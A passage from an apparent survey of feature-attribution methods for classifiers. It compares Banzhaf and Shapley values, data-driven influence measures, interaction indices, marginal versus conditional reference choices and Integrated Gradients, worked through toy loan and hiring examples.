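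They began with axioms close to Shapley's. Their version of symmetry requires that renaming the features, or the values a feature can take, not change a feature's influence. They then proved that symmetry, dummy and additivity together force every feature's influence to be 0.

Suppose one lender approves only applicants with a stable income, collateral and a guarantor, and another approves only applicants with a stable income and collateral but no guarantor. The two rules differ only in which value of the guarantor feature leads to approval, so by symmetry the guarantor has the same influence under both. Adding the rules gives one that approves everyone with a stable income and collateral, where the guarantor makes no difference and so has an influence of 0. By additivity, this 0 is the sum of the two equal influences, so each of them is also 0. The same argument applies to any rule that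 approves a single type of applicant. Every yes-or-no rule is a sum of such rules, so by additivity every influence is 0.

This result does not apply to Shapley and Banzhaf contributions, because they distinguish the applicant's values from the reference values. For an applicant with all three features, the guarantor's Banzhaf value is +1/4 at the first lender and −1/4 at the second, and the two cancel. Datta and colleagues note that the impossibility also disappears if one measures the influence of a particular value, such as "female", instead of gender as a whole.

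For whole features, they replaced additivity with an axiom called disjoint union. Suppose two data sets contain the same approved cases but entirely different rejected cases. A feature's influence on the combined data must then be the sum of its influences on the two sets, and likewise when "approved" and "rejected" trade places. With symmetry and dummy, this leaves only one measure, apart from a constant factor:

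influence of i = the sum, over every case a and every case b that differs from a only in feature i, of |label of a − label of b|

The measure counts how often changing one feature changes the label. For the loan classifier, with each of the eight possible applicants listed once, the counts are 6 for income and 2 each for collateral and the guarantor. Dividing by 8 gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 again.

This agreement holds when each feature has two values, the data contain every combination of values, and each feature always pushes the label in the same direction. The fraud filter that accepts a payment if its two countries match does not meet the last condition. Changing either country always changes the decision, so each country has the maximum influence of 1. Yet its Banzhaf contribution for the payment with two foreign addresses is 0, like its Shapley value, because −1 and +1 cancel. Counting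 changes without their signs avoids this cancellation but no longer shows whether a feature helped or hurt.

Datta and colleagues tried an extended version of the measure on Google's display advertising. They simulated 1,200 browser users with 12 combinations of gender, age group and language, and collected 32,451 ads. Across all the ads, the three features had similar influence (0.124, 0.120 and 0.141). For single ads, the highest influence was 0.167, for language on a Spanish-language ad that Google showed only to users who had chosen Spanish, compared with an average of 0.033 for language. Datta and colleagues describe the experiment as illustrative, which seems fair, since it mainly recovered an expected pattern.

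The measure needs pairs of cases that differ in exactly one feature. Datta and colleagues could create such pairs, but most data sets contain few of them, which seriously limits the measure's practical use. In *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017) found that the measure gave every feature an influence of 0 on the data they studied, because no two cases differed in only one feature. Quantitative Input Influence, a 2016 method, avoids the problem by using the classifier to label artificial cases.

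### Features that depend on one another

Counting all pairs equally can also give weight to combinations that rarely occur. Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez (2024), in *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems*, extended Datta and colleagues' measure to address this. The user sorts the features into groups whose members depend on one another. To measure a feature's influence, the method keeps only the cases in which every other group follows its expected pattern, such as all members present or all absent, and then counts changed labels as before.

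With two-valued features and complete data, this gives the Banzhaf-Owen value, a version of the Banzhaf value for players who belong to groups. If collateral and the guarantor form a group in the loan example, income's value falls from 3/4 to 1/2, because income is now added only to subsets that contain both of them or neither. The values of collateral and the guarantor stay at 1/4 each.

Davila-Pena and colleagues tested the measure on 17,565 front-seat occupants in American car crashes, using three classifiers that predicted whether each person died. One classifier, a support vector machine, predicted that nobody would die, although 777 people did, and every feature received an influence of 0. Davila-Pena and colleagues treat this as a distortion caused by unbalanced data. The zeros were useless as a description of crashes, but they described the classifier correctly, since no feature could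 change a prediction that never varied.

The researchers then took a balanced sample of 777 deaths and 777 survivors. With logistic regression, wearing a seat belt had the greatest influence both without groups and with groups chosen by a clustering algorithm. Its influence was 0 when the researchers chose the groups by hand. An analyst who uses this method therefore needs a good reason for the grouping and should probably report the results under more than one grouping.

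### Explaining one case from labelled data

Datta and colleagues' measure describes a whole data set. Sliwinski and colleagues wanted a measure for a single case that would still work without access to the classifier, and without pairs that differ in only one feature. They proposed six axioms:

- Shift invariance: adding the same amounts to every case changes nothing.
- Rotation and reflection faithfulness: rotating or reflecting the data does the same to the influences.
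- Continuity: influences do not jump when the data change slightly.
- Flip invariance: exchanging the two labels throughout changes nothing.
- Monotonicity: take a new case with a higher value of the feature than the case to explain. If the labels match, the new case cannot lower the feature's influence; if they differ, it cannot raise it.
- Non-bias: if coin tosses decide the labels of all the other cases, the expected influence of every feature is 0.

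They illustrate monotonicity with a bank that rejects an older applicant. Finding that the bank also rejected even older applicants strengthens the claim that age was the reason, and finding that it accepted some weakens the claim.

The measures that satisfy all six axioms have the form

influences for case x = the sum, over all other cases y, of (y − x) × α(distance from x to y) × s

where s is +1 if x and y have the same label and −1 if they do not, and α is any function that is never negative. Sliwinski and colleagues call them monotone influence measures. Each case with the same label pulls the result towards itself, and each case with the other label pushes it away.

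As an example, take an approved applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2, in tens of thousands of dollars, and let α be 1 divided by the squared distance. The data contain three other applicants:

| Income, savings | Decision | y − x | α | s | Effect on (income, savings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2 | Approved | (2, 0) | 1/4 | +1 | (+0.5, 0) |
| 2, 2 | Rejected | (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | (+1, 0) |
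| 3, 4 | Rejected | (0, 2) | 1/4 | −1 | (0, −0.5) |
| Sum | | | | | (+1.5, −0.5) |

The positive number for income means that, among similar applicants, higher income is associated with approval. It differs from a usual contribution because there is no reference applicant and no score to divide. The negative number for savings is based on one person, who may have been refused the loan for a reason that is not in the data.

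This kind of measure is related to the Banzhaf value. If every subset of features is treated as a case with label v and weight 1/distance, then summing a feature's influences over all subsets that lack it gives a fixed multiple of its Banzhaf value. In the loan example, the sums are 7, 7/3 and 7/3.

The axioms do not fix α, so two analysts can accept all six and still get different influences. The axioms also suit some data better than others. Monotonicity needs features whose values have an order, so it does not apply to profession or ethnicity. Rotation makes sense for the pixels of an image, which share a unit, but is hard to interpret for age and income, where measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would change which cases count as close.

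Sparse data are also a problem. Sliwinski and colleagues applied their measure to 12,156 images of happy and sad faces, each with 2,304 pixels. For one happy face, it highlighted a bright mouth with dark corners, and shifting the pixels accordingly seemed to widen the smile. For a tilted face, neither their measure nor the two alternatives they tried gave a meaningful result, probably because the data contained few tilted faces. Someone with access to the classifier can use it to label extra cases near the one of interest, but could then use other methods too.

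### Measuring how features work together

A single number per feature cannot show that collateral and the guarantor are substitutes, whereas income needs one of them to have any effect. The Banzhaf interaction index, which Patel and colleagues recommend for explaining models, gives a number to every set of features. For a pair i and j, it is the average, over all subsets T of the remaining features, of

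v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is what the two features contribute jointly, beyond what each contributes separately. Larger sets follow the same pattern of alternating signs, and for a single feature the index is the Banzhaf value.

In the loan example, collateral and the guarantor have no joint effect when income is unknown. When income is known, the expression is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either one is enough. The average is −1/2, which is negative because the two features are substitutes. For income and collateral, the expression is 1 without the guarantor and 0 with it, so the average is +1/2, which is positive because the two features need each other. The same is true of income and the guarantor.

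The interactions behind the Shapley value did not show that collateral and the guarantor are redundant. The term for these two features was 0 because it measured their joint effect when nothing else is known. The redundancy appeared only in the −1 term for all three features together, which doesn't show which of them are redundant.

Patel and colleagues proved that four axioms determine the index:

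- Symmetry: the result does not depend on how the features are numbered.
- Generalised 2-efficiency: if two features merge, the merged feature's interaction with any others is the sum of the two original interactions. Combining collateral and the guarantor gives "security" an interaction of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 with income.
- Limit condition: the index for the full set of features is its joint effect when nothing else is known.
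- Monotonicity: if a set's joint effect is at least as large in one model as in another whatever else is known, and sometimes larger, its index must be larger.

They also show that the index gives the highest-order coefficients of the polynomial that best fits v over all subsets. Banzhaf values come from a linear fit.

Their argument for monotonicity uses a model that multiplies three two-valued features by a constant c, with a reference of 0 for each. Any two of the features seem to interact more strongly as c grows. A rival index, Shapley-Taylor, gives each pair 0 when it covers interactions of up to three features, whatever c is. The Banzhaf index gives each pair c/2. (Patel and colleagues print c, but their formula gives half of that.)

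Such an index is most useful for a few features that someone already suspects of interacting, such as "not" and "bad" in a film review containing the phrase "not a bad movie". Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, too many for most readers to take in.

### How often the rankings differ

Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, tested whether Shapley and Banzhaf values put features in the same order. They used data on Boston house prices, a health survey called NHANES, health insurance customers and flight delays. For each, they trained a collection of fairly shallow decision trees and one deeper tree. They then counted the swaps needed to turn one value's ordering of the top features into the other's, averaged over individual predictions:

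| Data | Model | Maximum depth | Swaps, top 3 | Swaps, top 10 | Swaps, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Many trees | 6 | 0.02 | 1.05 | |
| NHANES | Many trees | 4 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 1.53 |
| Insurance | Many trees | 4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | |
| Flights | Many trees | 10 | 0.23 | 3.08 | 8.63 |
| Boston | One tree | 10 | 0.08 | 1.73 | |
| NHANES | One tree | 40 | 0.33 | 4.33 | 11.62 |
| Insurance | One tree | 60 | 1.10 | 6.79 | |
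| Flights | One tree | 100 | 0.84 | 6.39 | 14.11 |

On the shallow trees, the top three features were almost always in the same order. On the deep trees, the disagreement of 6.79 was large, since two random orderings of the same ten features would differ by about seven swaps on average. It was large even allowing for features that appear in only one of the two top tens, which the count includes.

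Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. In a decision tree, only features on the same path can interact, so a collection of depth-4 trees has no interactions among more than four features. The two values weight single features and pairs identically and differ only moderately for sets of three or four. A path with 40 different features allows much larger interactions, for which the two values can differ greatly.

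Numerical error accounts for another part. Karczmarz and colleagues built artificial trees in which only one feature should have a non-zero contribution. At a depth of about 50, rounding errors in the Shapley calculation reached about 1 and swamped the result, while the errors for Banzhaf values were negligible. On the deep insurance tree, two programs that should have produced the same Shapley values gave clearly different explanations of the same prediction. They ranked the top ten features differently even on the shallow NHANES trees.

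In the worst cases, which came from deep trees, the most important feature's contribution differed considerably. Karczmarz and colleagues attribute these differences largely to rounding. They may be right, but without exact Shapley values for the same predictions, the experiment cannot separate rounding errors from real differences between the two definitions. The evidence for similar rankings is therefore good for shallow trees and inconclusive for deep ones. Rounding errors also come from the algorithm, so a better one could remove them while still computing Shapley values.

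The two values agree more closely when averaged over a whole data set than in individual explanations. When Karczmarz and colleagues averaged the sizes of the contributions over all cases, both values ranked the most important features in the same order for three of the four collections of shallow trees. They also proved that the averages are exactly equal if every feature has two values, all combinations are equally common and serve as the reference, and each feature always pushes the score in one direction. Under these conditions, the average for the loan classifier is 3/8 for income and 1/8 for each of the other features, and any other weighting of the subsets would give the same numbers. Similar charts of overall importance are therefore poor evidence that two methods agree about a particular applicant.

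Biradar and colleagues did compare individual explanations, again using a shallow decision tree. The tree had a depth of 5 and predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They defined v(S) as 1 if some change to the features in S would reverse the prediction. Over 1,000 people, the average cosine similarity between the Shapley and Banzhaf values was 0.992, where 1 means the contributions are in the same proportions.

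Their paper also has an example in which a lender with four approval rules rejects an applicant, then drops two of the rules. Age's Shapley value rises from 0.417 to 0.666, and its Banzhaf value rises from 0.625 to 0.75. The paper mistakenly gives the second Banzhaf value as 0.375, which makes the two values seem to move in opposite directions. The correct value follows from the remaining rules, under which a change in age would reverse the decision only together with a change in either the loan's purpose or the credit score. This is the structure of the toy loan classifier, with age in the place of income.

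Shapley and Banzhaf values also share any instability that comes from the model. The probability at a decision tree leaf may come from a few dozen training cases, so a handful of new ones could change it. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add a chosen number of imaginary cases of unknown class to a tree's leaves and compute the range within which each contribution could fall. If 30 of a leaf's 50 cases belong to one class, two imaginary cases widen that class's probability from 0.6 to a range of 0.577 to 0.615. The paper concentrates on Shapley values, but the method also works for Banzhaf values with different coefficients. When the ranges of two features overlap, there is little point in arguing about whether Shapley or Banzhaf values rank them correctly.

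### Choosing between the two values

Karczmarz and colleagues recommend Banzhaf values for tree models because they are faster to compute, less prone to rounding errors and easier to interpret. (For other models, Kernel Banzhaf, a 2024 method, offers fast estimates.) They find the Shapley value harder to interpret because it depends on orderings of the features, although a 40-year-old man is the same person whether one mentions his age or his sex first. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the Shapley value averages over all orderings and so favours none, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive it from equal shares of interactions without using orderings.

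The more important difference is how the two values treat features that work only in large combinations. Suppose one lender requires all five of an applicant's documents, and another accepts any three. For an applicant who has all five, each document's Shapley value is 1/5 at both lenders. Its Banzhaf value is 1/16 at the strict lender, where a document matters only if the other four are known, and 3/8 at the lenient one. So the Banzhaf value, unlike the Shapley value, reflects how much more often a single document is decisive at the lenient lender. But the Banzhaf values add up to 5/16 at the strict lender and 15/8 at the lenient one, although the applicant's score is 1 at both.

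This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a lender gives 0.1 points for a stable income and 0.9 points for a complete set of five documents. Both methods assign 0.1 to income, but the Shapley value assigns 0.18 to each document and the Banzhaf value about 0.06. An applicant with a stable income and all five documents would lose 0.9 points by leaving out any one document and 0.1 by losing the income, so the Shapley ranking is more helpful here.

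Shapley values are therefore usually the safer default when a model may combine many features or when readers will treat the contributions as parts of a total. Banzhaf values are better for measuring how often a feature makes a difference, or when the division of the input into features is somewhat arbitrary, as when a parser splits text.

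## What it means to leave a feature out

Shapley and Banzhaf values both depend on v(S), the change in the score when only the features in S are known. The reference supplies values for the unknown features, so choosing a different reference can turn a positive contribution into a negative one.

### Four ways to fill in the blanks

Write f(z) for the classifier's score on an input z, and mix(S, z) for a spliced input that takes the features in S from the instance and the rest from z. Four definitions of v(S) are common:

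| Source of unknown values | v(S) |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference r | f(mix(S, r)) − f(r) |
| Uniform average | Average of f(mix(S, z)) over all possible inputs z, minus the average of f(z) over the same inputs |
| Marginal | Average of f(mix(S, z)) over cases z drawn from the data, minus the average of f(z) over the same cases |
| Conditional | Average of f(z) over only those cases z that match the instance on every feature in S, minus the average of f(z) over all cases |

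The loan example has so far used a fixed reference, an applicant with no stable income, collateral or guarantor. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead averaged uniformly over feature values because this makes no prior assumption about which values matter more, but it also gives rare and even impossible combinations the same weight as common ones. In earlier work they retrained the classifier on each subset of features, which avoided filling in values, but the resulting contributions describe many classifiers instead of one.

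The marginal choice draws the unknown features from their marginal distribution, which is their distribution regardless of the values of the known features. This use of "marginal" is unrelated to a feature's marginal contribution. Each case drawn supplies all the unknown features at once, so they keep their relationships with one another and lose only their relationships with the known features. A variant draws each feature from a different case, which can change even the total to be explained, the instance's score minus the average score. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of a score x₁ × x₂, where both features are 1 in half of all cases and both are 0 in the rest. The average score is 1/2 when whole cases are drawn and 1/4 when the features are drawn separately, so the total to be explained for the instance (1, 1) is 1/2 with the first method and 3/4 with the second.

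The marginal and conditional choices give the same values if the features are independent, which they rarely are. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP's v(S) by the conditional average, but Kernel SHAP approximates it with the marginal average by assuming independence. Sarpong and Commey report that the marginal choice is Kernel SHAP's default. TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, offers a marginal option and a "path-dependent" one, which estimates conditional averages from the training cases that followed each branch. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tried the path-dependent option on survey data about drug use and found that its values roughly tracked the marginal ones instead of the conditional ones. Two analysts can therefore report different quantities for the same prediction and call both "SHAP values".

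### A feature that copies another

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a minimal example of the difference. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns x₁. The input x₁ is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. The instance is (1, 1). Its score is 1, and the average score is 1/2.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
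| v of the empty set | 0 | 0 |
| v of x₁ alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v of x₂ alone | 0 | 1/2 |
| v of both | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley contribution of x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley contribution of x₂ | 0 | 1/4 |

The two choices differ only in the value they assign to knowing x₂ alone. Under the marginal choice, x₁ is still equally likely to take either value when x₂ is known. Under the conditional choice, knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, and therefore reveals the score. The conditional choice thus gives x₂ half of the credit, even though the model never uses it. The dummy axiom permits this because x₂ changes v.

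The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional choice also gave contributions to the other seven. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, it received conditional contributions even though the model didn't use it, and the contributions of the four real inputs shrank.

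The marginal choice has a different weakness. Finding v of x₁ alone requires scoring the input (1, 0), which cannot occur. This doesn't distort the contributions here because the model ignores x₂. But suppose we add 100 × (x₁ − x₂) to the score. The added term is 0 for every input that can occur, so users would see no change in the model's output. Yet the marginal contributions become 50.5 and −50, while the conditional ones remain 1/4 each.

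Frye and colleagues generalize this point. When features are tightly related, many different formulas give the same output for every realistic case. Conditional contributions are the same for all of these formulas, but marginal contributions depend on which one training happened to produce.

### Quantitative Input Influence and the moving company

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal choice by separating the facts about a person from the values entered into the program. A person's income and collateral may affect each other in the world, but each entered value helps determine the program's output, and one can change any entry without changing the others. Setting the entries in S and letting the rest vary as usual gives exactly the marginal average. This requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world, although other value functions do use a causal graph.

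Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, had already built a method on this idea. For one individual x, with a score of 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one, their basic measure is

influence of i = f(x) − the average of f(x with feature i taken from a randomly drawn case)

Like other methods that hide one feature at a time, this one gives every feature an influence of 0 when no single change affects the classification. That happened for more than half of 19,537 people from a census data set. Datta, Sen and Zick therefore also replace sets of features and combine the results with Shapley values. They draw all the replacement values for a set from the same case (Sundararajan and Najmi wrongly describe the method as drawing each feature separately). The method starts from the complete instance and removes features, but every ordering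 also occurs in reverse, so the results are the same as marginal Shapley contributions.

The main example is a moving company that uses a model to screen job applicants. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. The model approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces each woman's gender entry with a random one, and the number of approvals stays the same. Replacing lifting ability in the same way increases women's approvals by 20%. The analyst concludes that the model relies on lifting ability and not on gender. This could matter in a discrimination case, since the company might be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

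Suppose that half of the applicants are women, that 20% of the women and 60% of the men can lift the weights, and that the model hires exactly those who can. The average score is 0.4. For a woman who can lift the weights, the marginal contributions are +0.6 for lifting ability and 0 for gender. The conditional contributions are +0.7 for lifting ability and −0.1 for gender, because learning that an applicant is a woman lowers her expected score from 0.4 to 0.2.

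The marginal value of 0 for gender is correct about what the model uses, but it doesn't show that the company treats women fairly, since it hires them at a third of the rate for men. Datta, Sen and Zick instead explain the gap between the two groups' hiring rates, which here is 40 percentage points. Randomising the gender entry leaves the gap unchanged, while randomising lifting ability closes it. Lifting ability therefore accounts for the whole gap, and an investigator can then ask whether the job requires it.

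On fairness, Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional contributions could lead people to believe that a model uses a protected feature when it does not. Frye and colleagues warn that marginal contributions can conceal a dependence on such a feature. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the entry for sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one in 98.5% of cases, yet the marginal importance of sex fell to zero while its conditional importance stayed similar. An auditor would therefore be wrong to take the marginal zero as proof of fairness, or the conditional value as proof that the network responds to the entry.

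Conditional contributions can also have a misleading sign. Suppose, using Sundararajan and Najmi's numbers, that a scorecard gives 100 points for a stable income and 1 point for a guarantor, and that applicants come in three equally common kinds: those with both, those with only the income and those with only the guarantor. For an applicant with both, the guarantor's conditional contribution is −7.9 points, because applicants with a guarantor are less likely to have a stable income. For an applicant without a guarantor, the contribution is +16.1. Someone who took these signs as advice would drop their guarantor and lose a point. The marginal contributions are +1/3 with a guarantor and −2/3 without one, so their signs correctly show that a guarantor raises the score.

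### Inputs that cannot occur

Impossible inputs are not much of a problem for a linear model, because a feature's marginal contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, even when features are correlated. But a neural network may behave erratically on inputs unlike any in its training data. Frye and colleagues illustrate this with images of handwritten digits. Splicing some pixels of one digit into another produces scattered fragments, and the marginal average consists largely of the model's scores for such images.

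They also ran a test with a known right answer, using 10,000 generated cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all the features clustered around the same value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features clustered around the opposite value from the other 15, which made the case an outlier. A standard outlier detector classified every case correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features received the five largest Shapley contributions.

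Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers with minimal noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong much less often. The marginal explanations did worse because splicing two ordinary cases, one near 0 and one near 1, creates a new outlier, so the marginal calculation compared the real outlier with many artificial ones.

This is stronger evidence than most in the dispute because the test did not use either formula to define the right answer. The test does favour the conditional choice in one respect, since being an outlier depends on how features normally occur together. A loan rule that checks each entry separately would not raise the same difficulty.

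### Estimating the conditional average

The conditional choice also has a practical problem, because few cases match the instance exactly. If a lender records income to the dollar, an applicant may be the only one with that income, so fixing income leaves no other cases to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when all of an instance's values are unique in the data, whichever feature comes first in an ordering gets the entire amount, so all the features have equal Shapley contributions, including any that the model ignores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. One can average over near matches instead, but on the diabetes data, tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations gave different contributions.

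Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed several ways to estimate the conditional distribution:

- Assume that the features jointly follow a normal distribution, for which there is a formula.
- Use each feature's actual distribution, but model the relationships between features as if they were normal. Statisticians call this a Gaussian copula.
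- Use the real cases, weighted by how close they are to the instance on the known features.
- Use weighted cases when up to three features are known, and one of the other two methods when more are.

Weighted cases are combined with an assumed normal distribution because close matches become scarce as the number of known features grows. In a simulation with ten skewed, correlated features, Kernel SHAP's average error against the true conditional contributions was 1.18. Assuming a normal distribution reduced the error to 0.38, weighted cases reduced it to 0.31, and the combination reduced it to 0.20. TreeSHAP did no better than Kernel SHAP.

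Aas and colleagues then explained a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the combined method identified a group of features as the main reason for a higher risk, while Kernel SHAP identified the same group as the main reason for a lower risk. The true conditional contributions are unknown in this case, so we can't tell which explanation is more accurate, even though the difference would matter to the customer.

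Frye and colleagues trained additional models to estimate the conditional average. One is a generative model that fills in the missing features with plausible values and can be used with any classifier that uses the same data. Another predicts the classifier's score from an incomplete input, in which a special value marks the missing features. Since the average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error, training this second model to minimise squared error makes it estimate the conditional average directly.

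The drug survey had only ten yes-or-no features, so the researchers could compute the smallest possible squared error, 0.0436. Predicting the score directly gave an error of 0.0441, compared with 0.0536 for the generative model and 0.0634 for marginal averages. It also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative approach, but it requires training a new model for every classifier. With either approach, the explanation depends on a second trained model, which may have faults.

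### Why the experiments favour different sides

Some experiments in this dispute assume the answer. Aas and colleagues count any departure from the conditional contributions as an error, so the marginal contributions must score worse when the features are correlated. Janzing and colleagues tested the software from that project on linear models, and defined the correct contribution as each feature's weight times its distance from the average. This is the marginal contribution, so the conditional contributions had to score worse. These experiments measure how accurately a program computes a given definition, but they can't establish which definition is better.

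Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether contributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they offer an experiment for each. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley contribution and, in that order, replaced up to ten of them with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking used marginal Shapley contributions.

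That result was predictable because the model is linear in log-odds, so setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal contribution. The test also does not show which changes would help real applicants, who cannot set their age to the average and whose other features might change if their income did.

Chen and colleagues took measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to use only a few features from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional contributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal contributions, because conditional contributions also credit relevant genes that the model did not use. This advantage depends partly on the model. Chen and colleagues note that researchers in this field more often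 use Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, so that marginal contributions reflect the correlations too.

Frye and colleagues show theoretically why the conditional choice suits such work. As a classifier approaches the true probabilities, its conditional average for a set S approaches the true probability of the class given only the features in S. The contributions then describe how informative each feature is about the outcome and no longer depend on the particular classifier. When the researchers trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of features in the drug survey, the resulting importance values agreed with the conditional ones.

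### Choosing a reference for the loan

The loan classifier shows how much the answer can vary even when nobody makes a mistake. The applicant still has a stable income, collateral and a guarantor. For the last two rows, suppose that half of all applicants have both a stable income and collateral, the other half have neither, and half of each group has a guarantor.

| Source of unknown values | Amount to explain | Income | Collateral | Guarantor |
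|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with none of the three | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Applicant with only a stable income | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Applicant lacking only collateral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight combinations equally | 5/8 | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Marginal draws from the applicants | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| Conditional draws from the applicants | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

A fixed reference suits questions that compare an applicant with a particular person or standard, such as why this applicant got a loan when a neighbour did not. If the neighbour also has a stable income, income cannot explain the difference, however important it is to the classifier. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this effect deliberately when explaining decisions to rejected applicants. A reference that shares the applicant's age gives age a contribution of 0, which leaves only features the applicant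 might be able to change. But a lender could use the same technique to keep an embarrassing feature out of the explanation.

The uniform average is suitable when a rule's behaviour matters across all possible inputs, such as when a lender wants to check the rule before anyone has applied. The marginal choice shows which entries moved the program's score away from its average for actual applicants. It is the better default for an applicant who wants to know what the lender's program did, provided the program behaves sensibly on spliced inputs.

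The conditional choice suits someone who wants to know how much knowing each fact helps predict the decision. In the last row, collateral helps as much as income because the two always occur together. The guarantor gets 0 even though the classifier uses it, because every applicant with a stable income already has collateral, so a guarantor never changes a decision. If the lender attracted applicants with a stable income but no collateral, a guarantor would affect their decisions, and its conditional contribution could change without any change to the classifier.

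Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and they propose a reporting checklist for researchers to state theirs. For a loan decision, stating the assumptions means telling the applicant whom the lender compared them with.

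## Gradients, path integrals and fitted linear models

Every method so far switches a feature outright from the instance's value to another. Two other kinds are widely used. Gradient methods measure how the score responds to very small changes, and surrogate methods fit a simple model to the classifier's scores on altered copies of the instance. On the loan example, both produce the Shapley and Banzhaf values again.

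### The slope at the instance

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a prediction by the gradient of the class probability at the instance. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the probability changes when that feature rises slightly and the others stay fixed.

A slope alone does not show how much of the score is due to a feature, because it depends on the feature's units. Suppose an applicant's probability of approval rises by 0.02 for each extra thousand dollars of income. The slope is 0.02 if the lender records income in thousands of dollars and 0.00002 if it records dollars. Multiplying the slope by the difference between the applicant's income and a reference income gives an amount on the scale of the score. For a linear model, this product is the exact contribution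 because the slope is the same everywhere.

Baehrens and colleagues tried their method on a classifier that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. They computed gradients for 4,512 compounds and ranked the substructures by average slope. Nine of the ten substructures already known to cause mutations ranked near the top, and the five known to counteract them ranked near the bottom. The averages hid differences between individual compounds. Epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, had positive slopes in most compounds but slopes just below zero in steroids, where earlier research had found that epoxides do not cause mutations.

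The gradient does not show which features matter where the classifier's output is flat. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of cases in a row, the middle one belonging to a different class from the outer two. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the gradient there is 0, even though moving far enough to either side would change the class. The curvature at that point still shows which feature matters, but if the probability is constant over a whole region, the curvature is 0 too.

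Flat regions are common because a confident classifier's probability levels off near 0 and 1, and a decision tree's score is constant except where it jumps at a threshold. For classifiers that output only a label, Baehrens and colleagues fit a smooth substitute to the labels and take the substitute's gradient. Two classifiers that assign the same labels therefore get identical explanations, even if they compute those labels differently.

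### Adding up slopes along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a score that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. If the instance is x = 2 and the reference is x = 0, the score has risen by 1, yet the slope at the instance is 0. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope over the whole straight line from the reference r to the instance x:

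contribution of i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point r + t(x − r)] dt

Here t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the instance. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the contribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

The contributions sum to f(x) − f(r) if f is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere, as standard neural networks do. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and it is the same as efficiency with a fixed reference. It holds because each small step along the line changes the score by the sum of every feature's slope times its step, and these changes add up to f(x) − f(r). Completeness fails for a decision tree because the slopes are 0 wherever they exist and the integral leaves out the jumps.

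The choice of reference matters as much here as for the subset methods. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has a score near 0 and contains no signal, such as a black image. A score near 0 is not enough, because a picture of a microscope with tiny, deliberate alterations can also have a score of 0 for "elephant". If that picture were the reference, the contributions would partly reflect the alterations.

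With a black image as the reference, any pixel that is black in the instance gets a contribution of 0, because the factor xᵢ − rᵢ is 0. A panda's black ears therefore get no credit, even if the network recognises the panda by them. With a white reference, the ears would get credit, but the white fur would get none.

Integrated Gradients depends only on the scores a network produces. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this implementation invariance and notes that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation lack it. Those methods can give different contributions for two networks that return the same score for every input but calculate it differently.

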